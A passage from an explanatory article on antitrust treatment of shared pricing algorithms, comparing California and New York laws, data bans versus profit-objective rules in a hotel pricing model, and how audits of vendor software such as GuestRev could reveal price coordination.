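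EU courts may also be more willing than the Ninth Circuit to consider many separate contracts together. In *Delimitis* (1991), a dispute over a German pub's beer supply contract, the Court of Justice held that the contract's effect had to be judged together with that of similar contracts in the market. The court's concern was that brewers were shutting out competitors, so it's uncertain whether its reasoning would apply to software licences that raise prices.

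### What California and New York prohibit

Two American states passed laws on shared pricing algorithms in 2025. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to all industries. It defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any method that two or more people use and that relies on competitor data to influence a price or other commercial term. The data can be public or confidential.

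The law allows such algorithms but prohibits using or distributing one as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, which antitrust law would usually prohibit anyway. It also prohibits anyone who uses or distributes one from coercing another person into adopting its recommendations. This second rule is more useful against a vendor acting alone, because it doesn't require an agreement among the vendor's clients. Courts will have to decide what counts as coercion. Threatening to withdraw the software from a hotel that overrides the recommended rates seems a clear example, but scoring hotels on their overrides might not be.

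California also made it easier for antitrust complaints to survive a motion to dismiss. A complaint under the state's main antitrust law must plausibly allege a conspiracy, but it doesn't need to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action.

New York's law took effect in December 2025 and covers only rented homes. It applies to software with a "coordinating function", meaning it collects information such as rents, supply levels or lease dates from two or more landlords, processes it, and recommends rents or other lease terms. Landlords may not knowingly or recklessly set rents based on these recommendations. The law also bars anyone from knowingly or recklessly facilitating an agreement among landlords not to compete, including by licensing such software.

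| Rule | Competitors' data | The advice | Pressure to comply | The user's knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Part of the definition, but lawful to use | Lawful unless part of a conspiracy | Coercion prohibited | Matters for conspiracy but not for coercion |
| New York | Part of the definition, whether public or confidential | Landlords may not rely on it | Not specifically covered | The landlord must act knowingly or recklessly |
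| RealPage settlement | Recent confidential data mostly prohibited | Lawful | Restricted | Makes no difference |

New York's law comes closer to solving the problem of users who don't know they are being coordinated. A landlord that knows the software collects data from other landlords is probably at risk of liability, even if it doesn't know that the software raises their joint profit. California's law would not cover software that coordinates users without their knowledge if they follow its advice out of trust rather than under pressure.

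Because New York's law is broader, it also covers software that may be harmless. A tool that collects rent data from two small landlords and advises each to charge less would still have a coordinating function.

### Restrict the data or the design?

Many proposed remedies focus on data. In 2024, San Francisco banned the sale and use of rent-setting software that relies on competitors' non-public data. The landlord Greystar settled with the Justice Department a year later and agreed to stop using such software, according to Mondaq's *Algorithmic Pricing*.

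Data restrictions have practical advantages. An inspector can more easily check which records enter a program than determine its objective. Removing competitors' actual prices also makes it harder for an intermediary to notice a secret discount. A ban on pooling applies whether or not the users know what the software does.

But competition between two hotels can weaken even if they pool no data, for example if they use separate copies of a model that makes the same mistakes for both. The International Center for Law & Economics, which took the hotels' side in the Atlantic City appeal, asked whether petrol stations that use the same spreadsheet formula would also be breaking the law. The Third Circuit replied that the guests alleged much more than that. A rule that depends on pooled data would treat a shared language model much like a shared spreadsheet, even if the model had a far larger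 effect on prices.

In *A Remedy for Third-Party Pricing Algorithms* (2025), Harrington and the law professor Samuel Weinstein propose a remedy for cases where a vendor harms customers without its users' knowledge. Rules against price-fixing agreements don't help there, and punishing the users would make little sense, so a remedy has to target the vendor.

One way to do so would be to require the software to maximise each client's profit separately. Harrington and Ortner's model, in which only the software can tell weak market segments from strong ones, shows how such a rule would compare with a ban on data:

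| Situation | Price when demand is weak | Price when demand is strong | Profit per hotel, including the vendor's fee | Consumer surplus per hotel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cartel that can track demand | 120 | 180 | 11,700 | 5,850 |
| A cartel that can't track demand | 150 | 150 | 11,250 | 6,525 |
| A vendor that maximises its own fees | 70 | 130 | 10,450 | 10,225 |
| Software that maximises each hotel's own profit | 80 | 120 | 10,400 | 10,400 |
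| Independent hotels without software | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,900 |

If the hotels are running a cartel, removing the demand data without breaking up the cartel raises consumer surplus by only 675. Changing what the software maximises, while letting it keep all its data, raises consumer surplus by 4,550. By these figures, a data ban would leave most of the harm in place.

However, the ban could also break up the cartel. Hotels stay in the scheme partly because the software can track demand, and without that ability they would lose nothing by leaving and undercutting the others. Actual data bans are milder because they let the software use each client's own records and public information, so they would weaken the incentive to stay without removing it.

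The ranking is reversed for a vendor that only maximises its own fees. Customers gain 175 if the software has to maximise each hotel's own profit, and 675 if the hotels lose the demand data. Removing the data helps customers more because, in this model, they are worse off when prices follow demand closely, even without collusion. The model leaves out capacity limits, which can make higher prices on busy nights useful.

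Withholding information might also backfire, as it seemed to with the patient pricing programs in Wang and Ye's simulations.

*Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (MacKay and Weinstein, 2022) argues that pricing algorithms can harm consumers even when firms don't collude, and that governments should therefore go beyond antitrust law and regulate when and how firms set prices. A rule might, for instance, let petrol stations change their prices only once a day. Regulators could enforce it without proving that firms had an agreement or what their software maximises, but it would also restrict firms that use their software honestly.

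### What an audit would compare

A rule about what software maximises is only useful if someone can check compliance. The vendor's code may not show whether the software complies, because a program that has learned from data can raise joint profit without any line of code written for that purpose.

An audit can instead test the software's recommendations, as in Harrington's proposal to check whether prices rise with adoption at most levels of demand.

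For the seafront hotels, an auditor could run the software on records from a busy night and a quiet night, changing only whether the other hotel is a client. If having the other hotel as a client raised the recommended rate on both nights, that would suggest coordination. If it raised the rate only on the busy night, the software might just be responding more strongly to demand.

The auditor would need a working copy of the software, the ability to change its inputs, and a list of its clients. The auditor would also need each client's settings, since a minimum price chosen by the hotel could hide what the software would otherwise recommend.

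Even this may not be enough, because the number of clients may affect the software only during training or when the vendor redesigns it. Changing the client list in the current version would then not change its recommendations, even if the vendor had raised them as more hotels joined. The auditor would need older versions, or enough of the training data to rebuild the model as if fewer hotels had subscribed. Requiring vendors to keep old versions would therefore make audits much more informative.

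In private lawsuits, plaintiffs get such access only through discovery. They may need an audit to show that the software coordinates prices, but they can't get one unless a court already finds coordination plausible. The Third Circuit's ruling eases this problem by not requiring technical details at the start. A government can also get access in a settlement, as the Justice Department did with RealPage.

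Harrington suggests that plaintiffs could sometimes start by using public data to study whether clients' average prices rose as more competitors adopted the software. The hotels in both cities adopted GuestRev or its predecessor one at a time over a decade or more. The Atlantic City defendants argued that this showed they hadn't acted in parallel, but it is also the kind of variation such a study needs.

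The study would still be difficult because each city has only a few hotel companies and the period includes the 2008 recession. The Third Circuit also notes that software can become capable of coordination long after a hotel installs it. If so, prices might show no response to adoption in 2010 and a strong one in 2018.

An audit or price study also can't show what the managers knew. If an audit found that GuestRev maximised the hotels' joint profit, the Atlantic City guests would have strong evidence about Cendyn. But to prove that the hotels had fixed prices, the guests would still need emails, meeting notes or testimony showing that the managers understood what the hotels had joined.
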